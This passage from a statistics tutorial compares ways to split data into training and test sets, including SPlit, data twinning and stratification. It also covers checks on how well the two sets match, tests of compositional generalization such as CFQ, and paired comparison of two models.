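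DUPLEX, published in 1977, puts extreme records in both sets. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, it assigns the two records farthest apart to the training set, and the two farthest apart among the rest to the test set. It then adds records to the two sets alternately, according to their distance from the records already chosen. In the example, 20 and 95 go to training and 35 and 70 to testing. The test set now has its two patients, so it covers a wider range, but the other six patients, all between 50 and 65, go to training.

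Joseph and Vakayil (2021), in *SPlit*, tried both methods on 1,000 simulated records with two correlated, bell-shaped variables, choosing 100 for the test set. Both test sets had too many records at the edges and too few in the middle, so neither variable had the same distribution in the test set as in the data. A score on such a test set gives too much weight to unusual cases. Neither method considers the outcome. SPXY, a later variant, includes the outcome in the distance but also selects too many records at the edges.

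### Energy distance

To improve on these methods, one needs a measure of how well a test set represents the pool. Joseph and Vakayil use the energy distance. For test records *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ and pool records *z*₁, …, *z*<sub>N</sub>, it is

$$ED = \underbrace{\frac{2}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert u_i - z_j\rVert}_{\text{test to pool}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert u_i - u_j\rVert}_{\text{within test}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert}_{\text{within pool}}$$

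The double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance between two records, after rescaling every variable to have mean 0 and variance 1.

The test-to-pool term is twice the average distance from a test record to a pool record. It is small when the test records are where most of the data are, so minimising it alone would put every test record in the middle. The within-test term prevents this by subtracting the average distance between test records, which favours spreading them out. The within-pool term is the same for every split. Including it makes the energy distance 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

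For the ten patients, with ages left in years, the within-pool term is 20.4. The other terms depend on the two patients in the test set:

| Ages in the test set | Test to pool | Within test | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 62 (Kennard-Stone) | 27.4 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 35 and 70 (DUPLEX) | 43.0 | 17.5 | 5.1 |
| 50 and 65 (smallest possible) | 31.0 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

The best pair has one patient from the lower half and one from the upper half, neither of them extreme. A pair drawn at random has an energy distance of 9.1 on average, worse than all three. Random selection doesn't always produce a close match, but it has no built-in preference for the middle or the edges.

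The formula compares whole records, including the outcome if the analysts put it in. It therefore measures how well the joint distributions match, which separate checks on each variable cannot do.

There is also a theorem connecting energy distance to the accuracy of a test score. Mak and Joseph (2016), in *Support Points*, proved that for a fixed model with a sufficiently smooth loss,

$$|\text{score} - R| \leq C\sqrt{ED}$$

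where *C* depends on the model and the loss but not on which records are in the test set, and *ED* is the distance from the test set to the population. Nobody can calculate that distance, so in practice the pool stands in for the population. The theorem also requires more smoothness as the number of variables grows, and a loss that jumps between 0 and 1 isn't smooth at all. It therefore doesn't cover the hospital's error rate.

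How much the error shrinks is also uncertain. Vakayil and Joseph (2021), in *Data Twinning*, write that with minimised energy distance, halving the error would take about twice as many test records, instead of the four times as many that random sampling needs. Mak and Joseph proved a much smaller improvement over random sampling, by a power of the logarithm of *n*. They found larger gains in their simulations and suspect that the true rate is better than the one they proved.

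### SPlit

Finding the 2,000 records with the smallest energy distance would mean comparing an astronomical number of possible test sets. Vakayil and Joseph proved that the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known way to solve it quickly in every case. SPlit finds a good answer in two stages. It first works out where the ideal test records would be if they could be anywhere, and then picks the real records closest to those positions:

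1. Turn categories into numbers and rescale all the variables, including the outcome.
2. Start with 2,000 points drawn at random from the pool. Move each point towards the pool's records, with more weight on nearby records, and away from the other points. Repeat until the points settle. Mak and Joseph call the ideal positions support points.
3. Go through the points one at a time. For each, move the nearest record that is still available to the test set.
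4. Put the remaining records in the training set.

Taking the points one at a time in step 3 prevents two of them from being matched to the same record. The points can end up in slightly different places depending on where they start, so two runs may give somewhat different splits.

Joseph and Vakayil tested three ways of handling categories on 100 simulated records (21 red, 59 green and 20 blue), choosing 20 for testing. When they ignored colour, the test set had only two reds and three blues, although about four of each would have been proportional. Splitting each colour separately gave the right numbers, but some test records almost coincided. Coding the three colours as two numerical columns gave good balance and spread, so SPlit uses this method. The coding makes the proportions roughly right but, unlike stratification, doesn't guarantee exactly 100 readmissions.

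The data must not contain missing values, according to the software's manual, *Split a Dataset for Training and Testing* (Vakayil, Joseph and Mak, 2026). The user also has to choose numbers for ordered categories such as "poor", "good" and "excellent". Hospital records usually have gaps, so the analysts would have to fill them in or drop the incomplete records before splitting the data.

In their main experiments, Joseph and Vakayil tested SPlit on ten real datasets, five with a continuous outcome and five with a categorical one. They split each dataset 80/20, 500 times with SPlit and 500 times at random, and fitted two kinds of model each time. On a dataset of 1,030 concrete strength measurements, test errors varied much less across the SPlit splits than across the random ones, and the worst errors were much lower. The average error was also lower, with a larger improvement for a random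 forest than for a linear model. SPlit took 1.6 seconds to split this dataset. The other datasets showed a similar pattern, and on those with categorical outcomes, SPlit also did better than stratified random splitting.

SPlit is well suited to insurance claims because a few very large losses can dominate the score. In *Starting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Guo, Dong and Quan (2026) simulated such data and held out 30% for testing, 100 times with random splitting and 100 times with SPlit. They counted how many records above the 97th percentile landed in the test set, where the expected number was 90. The average was 89.86 with random splitting and 89.77 with SPlit, but the standard deviation fell from 7.72 to 1.28.

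Both averages are about right, so the methods differ in their spread. The expected number implies a pool of 10,000 records with 300 extremes. For that pool, the formula at the start of this section gives a standard deviation of 7.8 under random splitting, close to what they found. Stratifying on that threshold would have put exactly 90 extremes in every test set. SPlit has the advantage of also keeping the counts of extremes steady at other thresholds, without anyone having to choose them.

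Matched splits also suit very small datasets. *Sample selection from a given dataset to validate machine learning models* (Iooss, 2021) uses 90 records of nuclear reactor shutdowns, each with 25 variables, to predict whether iodine activity would exceed a threshold. Leaving out one record at a time gave an error rate of 18%. Iooss then used support points to choose test sets separately within each class. These gave error rates reasonably close to 18% when they held between 10 and 35% of the data. Error rates from random test sets of the same sizes varied very widely, which is to be expected because the standard error for 18 random records is about 9 percentage points.

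### Data twinning

SPlit is slow on large datasets because the work grows with the square of the number of records. Vakayil and Joseph's faster successor, data twinning, skips the ideal points and works directly with the records. For an 80/20 split, it goes through the pool in groups of five:

1. Rescale the variables and choose a starting record, such as the one farthest from the centre.
2. Find its four nearest neighbours among the unassigned records.
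3. Put the starting record in the test set and the four neighbours in the training set.
4. Find the unassigned record closest to the most distant of those four neighbours. Make it the new starting record and return to step 2.

The hospital's 10,000 records would form 2,000 groups of five, with one record from each group going to the test set. Because each group must contain a whole number of records, this method can hold out 20% or 25% of the data but not 30%.

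Vakayil and Joseph explain why this works by measuring the energy distance from the test set to the training set instead of to the pool. The two distances differ only by a constant factor, so the same split minimises both. The distance between the test and training sets has one term for how close the sets are to each other and one for the spread within each set. Kennard-Stone only spreads out the training set. DUPLEX spreads out both sets but doesn't bring them closer together. Twinning spreads out both sets and brings them close together, because the groups together cover all the data and every test record has four close neighbours in the training set.

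On 100,000 records with 16 variables, twinning was 27 times faster than SPlit, even though SPlit used 36 processor cores and twinning used only one. Twinning split about two million New York taxi trips in two minutes on a laptop, which Vakayil and Joseph estimate would have taken SPlit about a month. The two methods produced about equally close matches, with SPlit slightly ahead on small datasets and twinning on large ones.

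Twinning can also make folds for cross-validation, by giving each fold one record from every group or by repeatedly splitting the data in half. Vakayil and Joseph tested the second method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They tuned a linear model 500 times with matched folds and 500 times with random ones. Four matched folds gave steadier results than eight random ones, which could halve the fitting for models that are slow to train.

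### Better models or flattering scores

The lower average error in Joseph and Vakayil's experiments has two possible explanations. A random split already gives an unbiased score, so if another method's scores are lower on average, either its training sets produce better models or its test sets make the models look better than they are, which is a form of optimism.

There is evidence that a matched training set can produce a better model. In one experiment with the taxi data, Vakayil and Joseph fitted random forests to small samples of the training set, some as small as one trip in a thousand. Forests fitted to samples chosen by twinning made slightly smaller errors than those fitted to random samples. All the forests were tested on the same 414,859 trips, so an easier test set can't explain the difference. But choosing a sample well can help much more when it contains one trip in a thousand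 than when it contains 80% of them, because the smaller sample leaves out nearly all the trips.

Guo and colleagues measured the quality of the fit directly, by comparing the slope their model estimated with the true slope of 0.2252. The average error was 0.0059 after random splitting and 0.0015 after SPlit. This fourfold difference probably arose because the matched training sets reproduced the slope in their own pool very closely, and that slope happened to be close to the true one. In general, 70% of a pool can't reliably give a better estimate of the population's slope than the whole pool does. If each repeat had used a new pool, even fitting the model to all 10,000 records would have cut the error from random splitting by only about a sixth.

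Matching can make test scores too optimistic because the test set shares the training set's chance patterns. Suppose 50 patients in the pool have a rare condition and each has a 50% chance of being readmitted, so no model can predict their readmissions with more than 50% accuracy in the long run. By chance, 30 of the 50 were readmitted. A perfectly matched split puts 24 of the readmitted patients and 16 of the others in the training set, and a flexible model learns to predict readmission for the whole group. The test set has the same proportions, with 6 readmissions among 10 patients, so the model scores 60% on them.

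With a random split of i.i.d. records, knowing which outcome is more common in the training set doesn't help predict outcomes in the test set. Over many such pools, the model would be right about half the test patients, as it should be, but with perfect matching it would be right about 56% of them. Ordinary stratification has little of this problem because it fixes only the overall readmission rate. Methods that match the outcome together with all the features have more of it, especially for models flexible enough to learn chance patterns.

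Joseph and Vakayil recognised that SPlit makes the two sets depend on each other, and ran a simulation to look for bias. They generated 1,000 records in which the outcome was the square of a single feature plus noise, and fitted polynomials by least squares. They knew the true relationship, so they could calculate each model's expected error and compare it with the test score. They did this 100 times with 10% of the records held out and again with 50%, and report that SPlit's bias was small compared with the other methods.

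The result is reassuring for simple models, but a polynomial with a few coefficients hardly overfits 900 training records. With 6 coefficients, its average squared error is about 0.7% below the noise variance on the training records and is expected to be about 0.7% above it on new ones. Even if a matched test set behaved like more training records, the score would be only about 1.3% too low. A random forest's score can be too low by far more, as the pain study in the first section showed. Joseph and Vakayil saw their larger improvements with random forests, which the simulation didn't include.

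The same doubt applies to *Similarity Based Stratified Splitting* (Farias, Ludermir and Bastos-Filho, 2020). The method takes ten similar records of the same class and puts one in each of ten folds. Across 22 datasets and four kinds of model, average test accuracy was 83.1%, against 82.0% with ordinary stratified folds, and it varied less from fold to fold. Farias and colleagues conclude that the method trains better classifiers. But they measured its accuracy only on the matched folds, so the estimate could be too high by some or all of the extra 1.1 points. Testing both sets of models on a separate random sample would show whether the classifiers are better.

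The question mainly affects how far the hospital can trust the score. If the analysts refit the chosen model on all 10,000 records after the test, as Joseph and Vakayil expect people to do, the final model no longer benefits from a better training set, but any optimism in the reported score remains.

### What is given up when selection is no longer random

The margins of error in the previous section depend on random selection. A stratified split keeps most of the randomness, since chance still decides which records of each class go into each set. The ordinary standard error of 0.541 points is then slightly too large, which makes the margin of error conservative. For SPlit and twinning, there is no simple formula for the margin of error of a single score.

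Repeating a matched split doesn't provide a valid standard error for the score. The analysts could run SPlit 500 times and find that the score barely changes, but all 500 test sets would come from the same 10,000 admissions, and another 10,000 would have given a somewhat different score. Even if a test set represented the pool perfectly, the score would still have a standard error of √(0.0586/10,000), or 0.24 points. That is less than half the standard error with a random test set, but scores from repeated matched splits could easily vary by less than 0.24 points, which would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

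Random selection also treats every variable alike, including those nobody recorded. If living alone makes readmission more likely but isn't in the file, a random split still favours neither set. Matching on distance doesn't guarantee this, though it may do no harm. Farias and colleagues consider the objection that real patients arrive at random while their method does not select at random. They reply that if future data look very different from the matched sets, the dataset probably didn't represent the population and the researchers should collect more data. That is good advice, but it doesn't address the dependence between the two sets, which can make a score too favourable even when the pool is perfectly representative.

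The analysts also have to decide what counts as similar. Iooss points out that support points give every input equal importance, even those with no influence on the outcome, and suggests identifying the important ones first. With 40 unrelated features, two patients with the same outcome are typically about 8.9 units apart after rescaling, and a difference in outcome raises that only to about 10. Readmission, the outcome the hospital cares about most, therefore has little effect on which records count as close. The analysts could run the algorithm separately for patients with and without a readmission, as Iooss did for the two classes of reactor record. This would fix the number of readmissions in each set, but with some risk of producing the near-duplicate test records that Joseph and Vakayil saw.

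Splitting similar records between the training and test sets is also risky when they are similar because they belong to the same patient. Joseph and Vakayil exclude time series because their method assumes independent records.

Twinning gives up randomness, but it produces the same split every time from a given starting record, so analysts who commit to that record in advance can't split again to get a better score. A random split offers the same protection if they publish the seed before fitting any models.

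For a pool the size of the hospital's, stratifying on outcome and type of admission is probably the better choice, because it removes the variation in the number of readmissions and the analysts can still calculate a margin of error. SPlit or twinning makes more sense when a few extreme values dominate the score, or when there are as few records as in the reactor study. Analysts who use either method with a flexible model should also cross-validate with ordinary random folds. If the score on the matched test set is clearly better than the cross-validated score, it may overstate how well the model generalises.

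## Checking the match, and what equal marginals leave open

After splitting the pool, analysts usually check that the two sets look alike. Published studies often print a table showing each variable's average or percentage in each set, with a p-value for the difference. If every p-value is above 0.05, the researchers report no significant difference and check no further. But after a random split, those p-values carry almost no information, and a table with one row per variable can't show whether the variables combine in the same way in both sets.

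### Checks on one variable at a time

For a variable with categories, the usual check is the chi-square test. Suppose a random split puts 840 of the hospital's 4,000 emergency admissions in the test set, when an exact fifth would be 800. Emergencies then make up 42% of the test set and 39.5% of the training set. The test compares each of the four counts (emergency and planned, in each set) with the count that exact proportions would give:

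$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} = \frac{40^2}{800} + \frac{40^2}{1{,}200} + \frac{40^2}{3{,}200} + \frac{40^2}{4{,}800} \approx 4.17$$

About 4% of random splits produce a value at least this large by chance, so the p-value is 0.04 and the difference counts as statistically significant. Cramér's V measures the size of the difference. With two sets, V is the square root of χ²/n, where n is the number of records, so here it is √(4.17/10,000), or 0.02. V is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the sets share no category, so this difference is tiny despite being statistically significant.

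For a continuous variable such as age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (KS test) compares the share of patients in each set who are that age or younger, at every possible age. Its statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 61% of training patients and 58% of test patients are 75 or younger, and no other age gives a wider gap, *D* is 0.03.

The KS test is poor at detecting a few extreme values, because one record in a test set of 2,000 moves the curve by only 0.05 percentage points. Those few values can still change a score a great deal. In *MDAS*, Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) predicted the weight of 4,177 abalone (a shellfish) from their height, using data with two obvious outliers. The model fitted the test records better than the training records when both outliers were in the training set, but its fit to the test records was much worse when one outlier was in the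 test set.

### Checks on all the variables together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a kernel, a function *k* that gives 1 for two identical records and something close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{train, train}) + \overline{k}(\text{test, test}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{train, test})$$

where each bar stands for an average over all pairs. If the sets match, two records from the same set are no more alike on average than two from different sets, and the result is 0. The formula has the same structure as the energy distance in the previous section, with similarities in place of distances.

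An MMD of, say, 0.01 means little by itself, so analysts usually run a permutation test. They randomly reassign the records to the two sets many times, calculate the MMD each time, and see where the real value falls among the results.

Analysts can also train a classifier to predict which set a record came from. They label every row "training" or "test", include the outcome among the columns, and cross-validate. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier separated the sets no better than chance. Accuracy would be misleading here, since predicting "training" every time is right for 80% of the hospital's records. The classifier has a practical advantage over MMD, because analysts can see where the sets differ by checking which variables it relies on most. But it can only detect differences that its type of model can represent.

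Ghosh and colleagues propose a simpler measure called MDAS. It averages the squared distance from each record to the mean of the other set, in both directions. The distances are measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between variables. When two large sets match, MDAS is close to the number of variables.

### What a p-value means after a random split

All these checks can produce a p-value for the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. After a random split of the pool, that hypothesis is true by construction, so any significant result is a false alarm. With 40 unrelated variables and a threshold of 0.05, about two will look significant, and the chance of at least one is 87%. For the same reason, medical statisticians object to testing whether the groups in a randomised trial differed at the start.

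Ghosh and colleagues used such a test to judge splits. They compared the MDAS of a given split with that of many other random splits of the same data, and rejected the split if its value was among the largest 5%. Of four ordinary random splits, two of the abalone data and two of a dataset on diamonds, they rejected two (p = 0.005 and 0.025). These p-values are correct as rankings, since both splits were unusually uneven, but the procedure rejects one random split in twenty whatever the data. Discarding those splits and drawing again is a mild form of matching, which does little harm if the analysts set the rule before they see any scores.

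A large p-value isn't much comfort either, because the test's sensitivity depends on the number of records. For an 80/20 split, the KS test calls a gap significant at these sizes:

| Records in the pool | Smallest significant gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.34 |

A clinic with 200 records could report no significant difference in age between its training and test sets even if 60% of the training patients and only 40% of the test patients were under 70. A hospital network with a million records might find a significant difference of half a percentage point, which is too small to matter in practice.

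After a matched split, the p-values mean even less. If the analysts stratified on readmission, the p-value for readmission is 1, which only confirms that the software stratified the split correctly.

P-values are useful when analysts don't know how the split was made, or suspect a mistake. If someone meant to shuffle the file but took the first 8,000 rows of a list sorted by ward, the p-value for ward will be so small that chance can't explain the difference between the training and test sets.

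In other cases, it is better to report an effect size: Cramér's V, *D*, or the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. The analysts can then work out how far an imbalance could have moved the score. If the model is wrong for 6% of emergency patients and 3.5% of planned ones, its error rate would be 4.5% with 40% emergencies and 4.55% with the 42% in the uneven test set. The imbalance adds 0.05 percentage points to a score whose standard error is 0.46 points. To remove even that, the analysts can calculate a separate error rate for each type of admission and average the two, with weights of 40% for emergency and 60% for planned.

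### A comparison of splitting methods on fifteen datasets

Tan and Grellois (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train—Test Splitting Methods*, used several of these checks to compare six splitting methods. They used each method to make 70/30 splits of 15 public classification datasets of 150 to 253,680 records. Five of the methods already existed, including Kennard-Stone, DUPLEX and a version of SPXY. The sixth, their own, starts from a stratified split and swaps records between the sets whenever a swap lowers the MMD or improves the class balance.

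They converted each check to a similarity score between 0 and 100%. The chi-square score is 1 − *V* and the KS score is 1 − *D*. For MMD, they reshuffled the records 50 times and calculated *z*, the number of standard deviations by which the real split's MMD exceeded the reshuffled average. The MMD score is 100% if *z* is negative and *e*<sup>−*z*</sup> otherwise. They then used software to try several kinds of model on each split, tune the best one and report its F1 on the test set. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real.

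| Method | Chi-square (%) | KS (%) | MMD (%) | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0 | 93.7 | 78.9 | 0.860 |
| Stratified | 87.7 | 94.1 | 80.2 | 0.866 |
| Kennard-Stone | 78.9 | 79.7 | 6.9 | 0.865 |
| SPXY | 83.3 | 85.9 | 9.7 | 0.868 |
| DUPLEX | 86.9 | 89.4 | 30.0 | 0.849 |
| Optimised by swapping | 88.2 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 0.874 |

The low MMD scores for Kennard-Stone and SPXY are convincing, and they fit Joseph and Vakayil's plots of where such methods put their test records. Kennard-Stone scores 79.7% on the KS test but only 6.9% on MMD, partly because the scores use different scales. The KS score measures how large a difference is, while the MMD score measures how unlikely it would be after a random split, and in a large dataset even a small difference is unlikely.

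This also affects how to read the scores near the top. Tan and Grellois set 90% as the target for a good split, but a perfectly ordinary random split often misses it. If *z* follows a bell curve, half of all random splits have a negative *z* and score 100%, and the other half score 52% on average. The overall average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + e^{1/2}\,\Phi(-1) \approx 0.76$$

where Φ(−1) is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. The real distribution of *z* is probably somewhat skewed, which would raise this a little. The averages of 78.9% for random and 80.2% for stratified splits are therefore about what chance would give. The 89% for the swapping method shows that the swapping worked, since the method minimises the MMD and the score is based on the MMD.

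Tan and Grellois also claim that stratifying on the class can unbalance the joint distribution of the features. Their evidence is that stratified splits of three datasets had near-perfect chi-square and KS scores but MMD scores of only 18.6%, 20.4% and 28.7% (*z* values of about 1.7, 1.6 and 1.2). A random split reaches a *z* of 1.2 or more about one time in nine, so we should expect one or two such scores among 15 datasets, and three or more about one time in five.

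It is also hard to see how stratification could have this effect, because a stratified split draws at random within each class, like a random split that happened to get the class proportions right. Testing the claim would require stratifying the same dataset many times and comparing the MMDs with those of many random splits. Tan and Grellois made one split per method and dataset, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure variation between random seeds. On the largest dataset, their own method scored 11.9%, below the 28.7% for stratification, although they describe this as an improvement.

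The F1 scores don't show which method is best. The highest and lowest averages are only 0.025 apart, and each method has its own test set, so a higher score may mean a better model or easier test records. Small datasets also add a lot of noise. On the iris data, with 45 flowers in the test set, the random split gave a perfect F1 and the stratified split gave 0.911, a difference of four flowers. Those four flowers lower the stratified average over all 15 datasets by 0.006, which equals the difference between the random and stratified averages in the table.

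Tan and Grellois then divided the datasets by whether random splitting gave an F1 below 0.85. Every other method did better than random splitting in the low group and worse in the high group. They conclude that the method matters most for difficult datasets. But some datasets were in the low group partly because the random split was unlucky, and a second split of any kind would probably do better on those. The stratified scores follow this pattern, with an average gain of 0.036 in the low group and a loss of 0.019 in the high group, even though stratified splitting is nearly the same as random splitting. Scoring all the models on one separate random test set would be a fairer comparison.

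### Equal marginals with opposite relationships

Two sets can match perfectly on every variable and still be as different as they could be for the purpose of prediction. Take a feature *x* and an outcome *y*, each of which is 0 or 1, in a training set of 8,000 and a test set of 2,000:

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0, *y* = 0 | 3,600 | 100 |
| *x* = 0, *y* = 1 | 400 | 900 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = 0 | 400 | 900 |
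| *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | 3,600 | 100 |

In both sets, *x* is 1 in exactly half the rows, and so is *y*. But *y* equals *x* in 90% of the training rows and only 10% of the test rows. Any sensible method will learn from the training set to predict *y* = *x*. Its accuracy will then drop from 90% on the training set to 10% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Checks on one variable at a time miss this completely. Checks on whole records can detect it, depending on how the analysts set them up:

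| Check | Value for a perfect match | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V, for *x* or for *y* | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², similarities of *x* and *y* added | 0 | 0 |
| MMD², similarities of *x* and *y* multiplied | 0 | 0.64 |
| AUC of a classifier using *x* and *y* separately | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUC of a classifier that also uses whether *x* = *y* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MDAS, sets of 8,000 and 2,000 | 2 | 2.6 |
| MDAS, sets of equal size | 2 | 2 |

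Adding the similarities on *x* and *y* turns MMD into a sum of separate checks on each variable, so it can't detect a difference in how the variables combine. Multiplying the similarities makes two records count as alike only if they agree on both variables. A logistic regression with one term for *x* and one for *y* also can't detect a difference in how the variables combine.

MDAS also fails, because when the two sets are the same size it measures only the difference in their means. Ghosh and colleagues prove that MDAS is the sum of two terms. One measures the difference in means, and the other compares each set's covariances (how its variables move together) with the average across the two sets. When the sets are the same size, any excess over that average in one is exactly offset by a shortfall in the other, so the covariance term has the same value for every split.

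The relevant measure for the score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two joint distributions:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\big|P_{\text{train}}(x,y) - P_{\text{test}}(x,y)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 \times 0.40) = 0.80$$

For any loss between 0 and 1, a fixed model's average loss under one distribution can differ from its average loss under the other by at most *TV*. This example reaches that limit, since accuracy falls by 80 points. If the two sets are weighted equally, the best possible accuracy for a classifier that tells them apart is (1 + *TV*)/2, which is 90% here. An accuracy of 55% therefore implies that *TV* is at least 0.1, but *TV* could be larger, because a better classifier might get more than 55%.

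Matching every pair of variables isn't enough either. Suppose two binary features are independent and evenly split. In the training set, *y* is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, and in the test set this rule is reversed. Each variable and each pair of variables has the same distribution in both sets, but the accuracy of the learned rule falls from 100% to 0%. With 40 variables there are 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so nobody can check all the combinations one by one.

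Random splitting protects against this problem without any checking. In the example, *y* equals *x* in 7,400 of the 10,000 rows. A random test set of 2,000 would contain about 1,480 such rows, with a standard deviation of 17.5, and would essentially never contain only 200. Random splitting protects every combination of variables, as well as variables nobody recorded. Equal marginals confirm that protection only for each variable separately, and they are even less informative about a split that wasn't random.

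### Keeping the parts equal and changing the combinations

In the example above, the rule that held in the training data was false in the test set, so no model could have done well. A less extreme version keeps the rule the same and changes only which combinations of familiar parts appear. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) tested this in a controlled experiment with computer-generated questions in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*.

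Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each paired with the database query that answers it. The model has to translate the question into the query. Because a set of rules generated every question, the researchers knew exactly which parts (atoms) and which combinations of parts (compounds) each one contained. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar atoms in a new way.

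They measured the difference between the sets with

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of part or combination *k* in the training set and *q*<sub>k</sub> its share in the test set. *D* is 0 if all the shares are equal and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they used 0.1, so that it matters more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. An algorithm then built the sets one question at a time, keeping the atom divergence at 0.02 or less while pushing the compound divergence as high as it would go, to about 0.7. By the compound measure, the two-variable example scores only 0.15, because all four combinations of *x* and *y* occur in its training set.

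The researchers trained three kinds of neural network, each on about 96,000 questions. The networks translated between 97.4 and 98.5% of the test questions correctly on random splits, and between 14.9 and 18.9% on the splits with new combinations. A typical mistake was to leave something out, such as the word "female" in a question about a female film producer.

Test questions in these splits were also somewhat longer on average than training questions, which could have explained part of the drop. To check, the researchers made a series of splits with compound divergences between 0 and the maximum. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose. Across all the splits, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11 to 22%. These networks could therefore get almost any score on a test set with matching parts, depending on how the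 parts were combined.

### How later language models score

Later systems have improved on the low scores of 2019. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, list the scores of several of these systems on the same splits and add their own. They had Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code, break each question into simpler ones and translate those in order. For each question, they also showed it a few relevant examples from a pool of 1,000, which is about 1% of the training data. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two smaller open models on the full training sets, then trained them further by rewarding correct queries.

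| System | Average accuracy on the three CFQ splits (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 17.9 | Keysers and colleagues |
| T5-3B, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned | 49.5 | Drozdov and colleagues |
| T5-3B with a simplified query format | 83.9 | Drozdov and colleagues |
| LeAR, a specialised design | 90.9 | Drozdov and colleagues |
| Codex with step-by-step prompting | 95.0 | Drozdov and colleagues |
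| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 81.1 | Fu and Liu |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with rewards as well | 83.9 | Fu and Liu |

The Llama model dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so its scores don't show a limit for language models in general. Writing the queries in a simpler form alone raised the same T5 model's score from 49.5% to 83.9%, so the query language evidently caused part of the original difficulty.

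Pretraining could also explain the higher scores. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that the test combinations may already have appeared in a model's pretraining text, which they call combination leakage. The split controls the training set but not the pretraining text. Drozdov and colleagues thought such leakage unlikely because Codex scored 80.8% on a sample of 500 questions when they only showed it examples, against 94.4% with their method. This is reasonable evidence that the method helped, but it doesn't rule out that leakage contributed to both scores.

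Newer tests suggest that some models still struggle with new combinations. In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) built questions such as "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" out of smaller ones, and made sure all the pieces appeared in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on questions with up to 75, 50 or 25% of the links in the full question, and its F1 on the largest questions was 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 respectively. The test questions were also larger than the training ones, so size probably explains some of the drop.

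*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) used a more tightly controlled experiment. It trained small networks to predict the result of applying several simple operations to a string of letters, such as sorting it or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on new sequences of the same operations. The networks appeared to cope with many of these, but different sequences can have the same effect. For many strings, taking the vowels and then the most common letter gives the same result as the reverse order. When no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, the accuracy of networks trained only on final results fell to nearly zero.

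Pruthi and colleagues also started from sets in which every operation was equally common at every position, then gradually made the operations' positions differ between training and test. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, even for networks that had learned to write out the intermediate steps. Checking only the overall frequency of each operation would therefore have missed a difference that affected accuracy.

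### Holding out a combination of patients

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a closely matched test set can't show whether a model is robust, and recommend a second test on records that differ somewhat from the training set. The hospital's analysts could use the CFQ design for this second test. The original method requires knowing the rules behind every record, but there are looser versions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), for example, applies one to questions that people wrote, defining the combinations from the target queries alone. For hospital records, the variables can serve as the parts being combined.

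Suppose 10% of patients have diabetes, among emergency and planned admissions alike. The analysts could set aside some of the records and divide the rest like this:

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, diabetes | 0 | 400 |
| Emergency, no diabetes | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Planned, diabetes | 500 | 0 |
| Planned, no diabetes | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| All | 5,000 | 4,000 |

In both sets, 40% of patients are emergencies and 10% have diabetes, so a table of marginal distributions would show an exact match for these two variables. But the training set contains no emergency patients with diabetes. The model's error on the 400 in the test set shows how well it handles this combination after training on each characteristic only separately.

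For comparison, the analysts need the error on the same 400 patients from models trained on other patients like them. They can get this by cross-validating on ordinary random folds, with training sets of about the same size. If the two errors are similar, the model probably doesn't depend much on having seen this combination. But at a readmission rate of 8%, only about 32 of the 400 patients would have been readmitted. The standard error of recall would then be about 8 percentage points, so the analysts could detect only a large difference.

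## Comparing models on one split

The F1 scores in Tan and Grellois's comparison came from different test records. Testing two models on the same records makes the comparison fairer. If the test set happens to contain many patients whose readmissions are hard to predict, both models score worse, but the difference between their scores changes much less than either score.

### The paired calculation

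Suppose the hospital's analysts have finished two models, A and B, and run both on the 2,000 test records:

| | B right | B wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,825 | 50 | 1,875 |
| A wrong | 70 | 55 | 125 |
| All | 1,895 | 105 | 2,000 |

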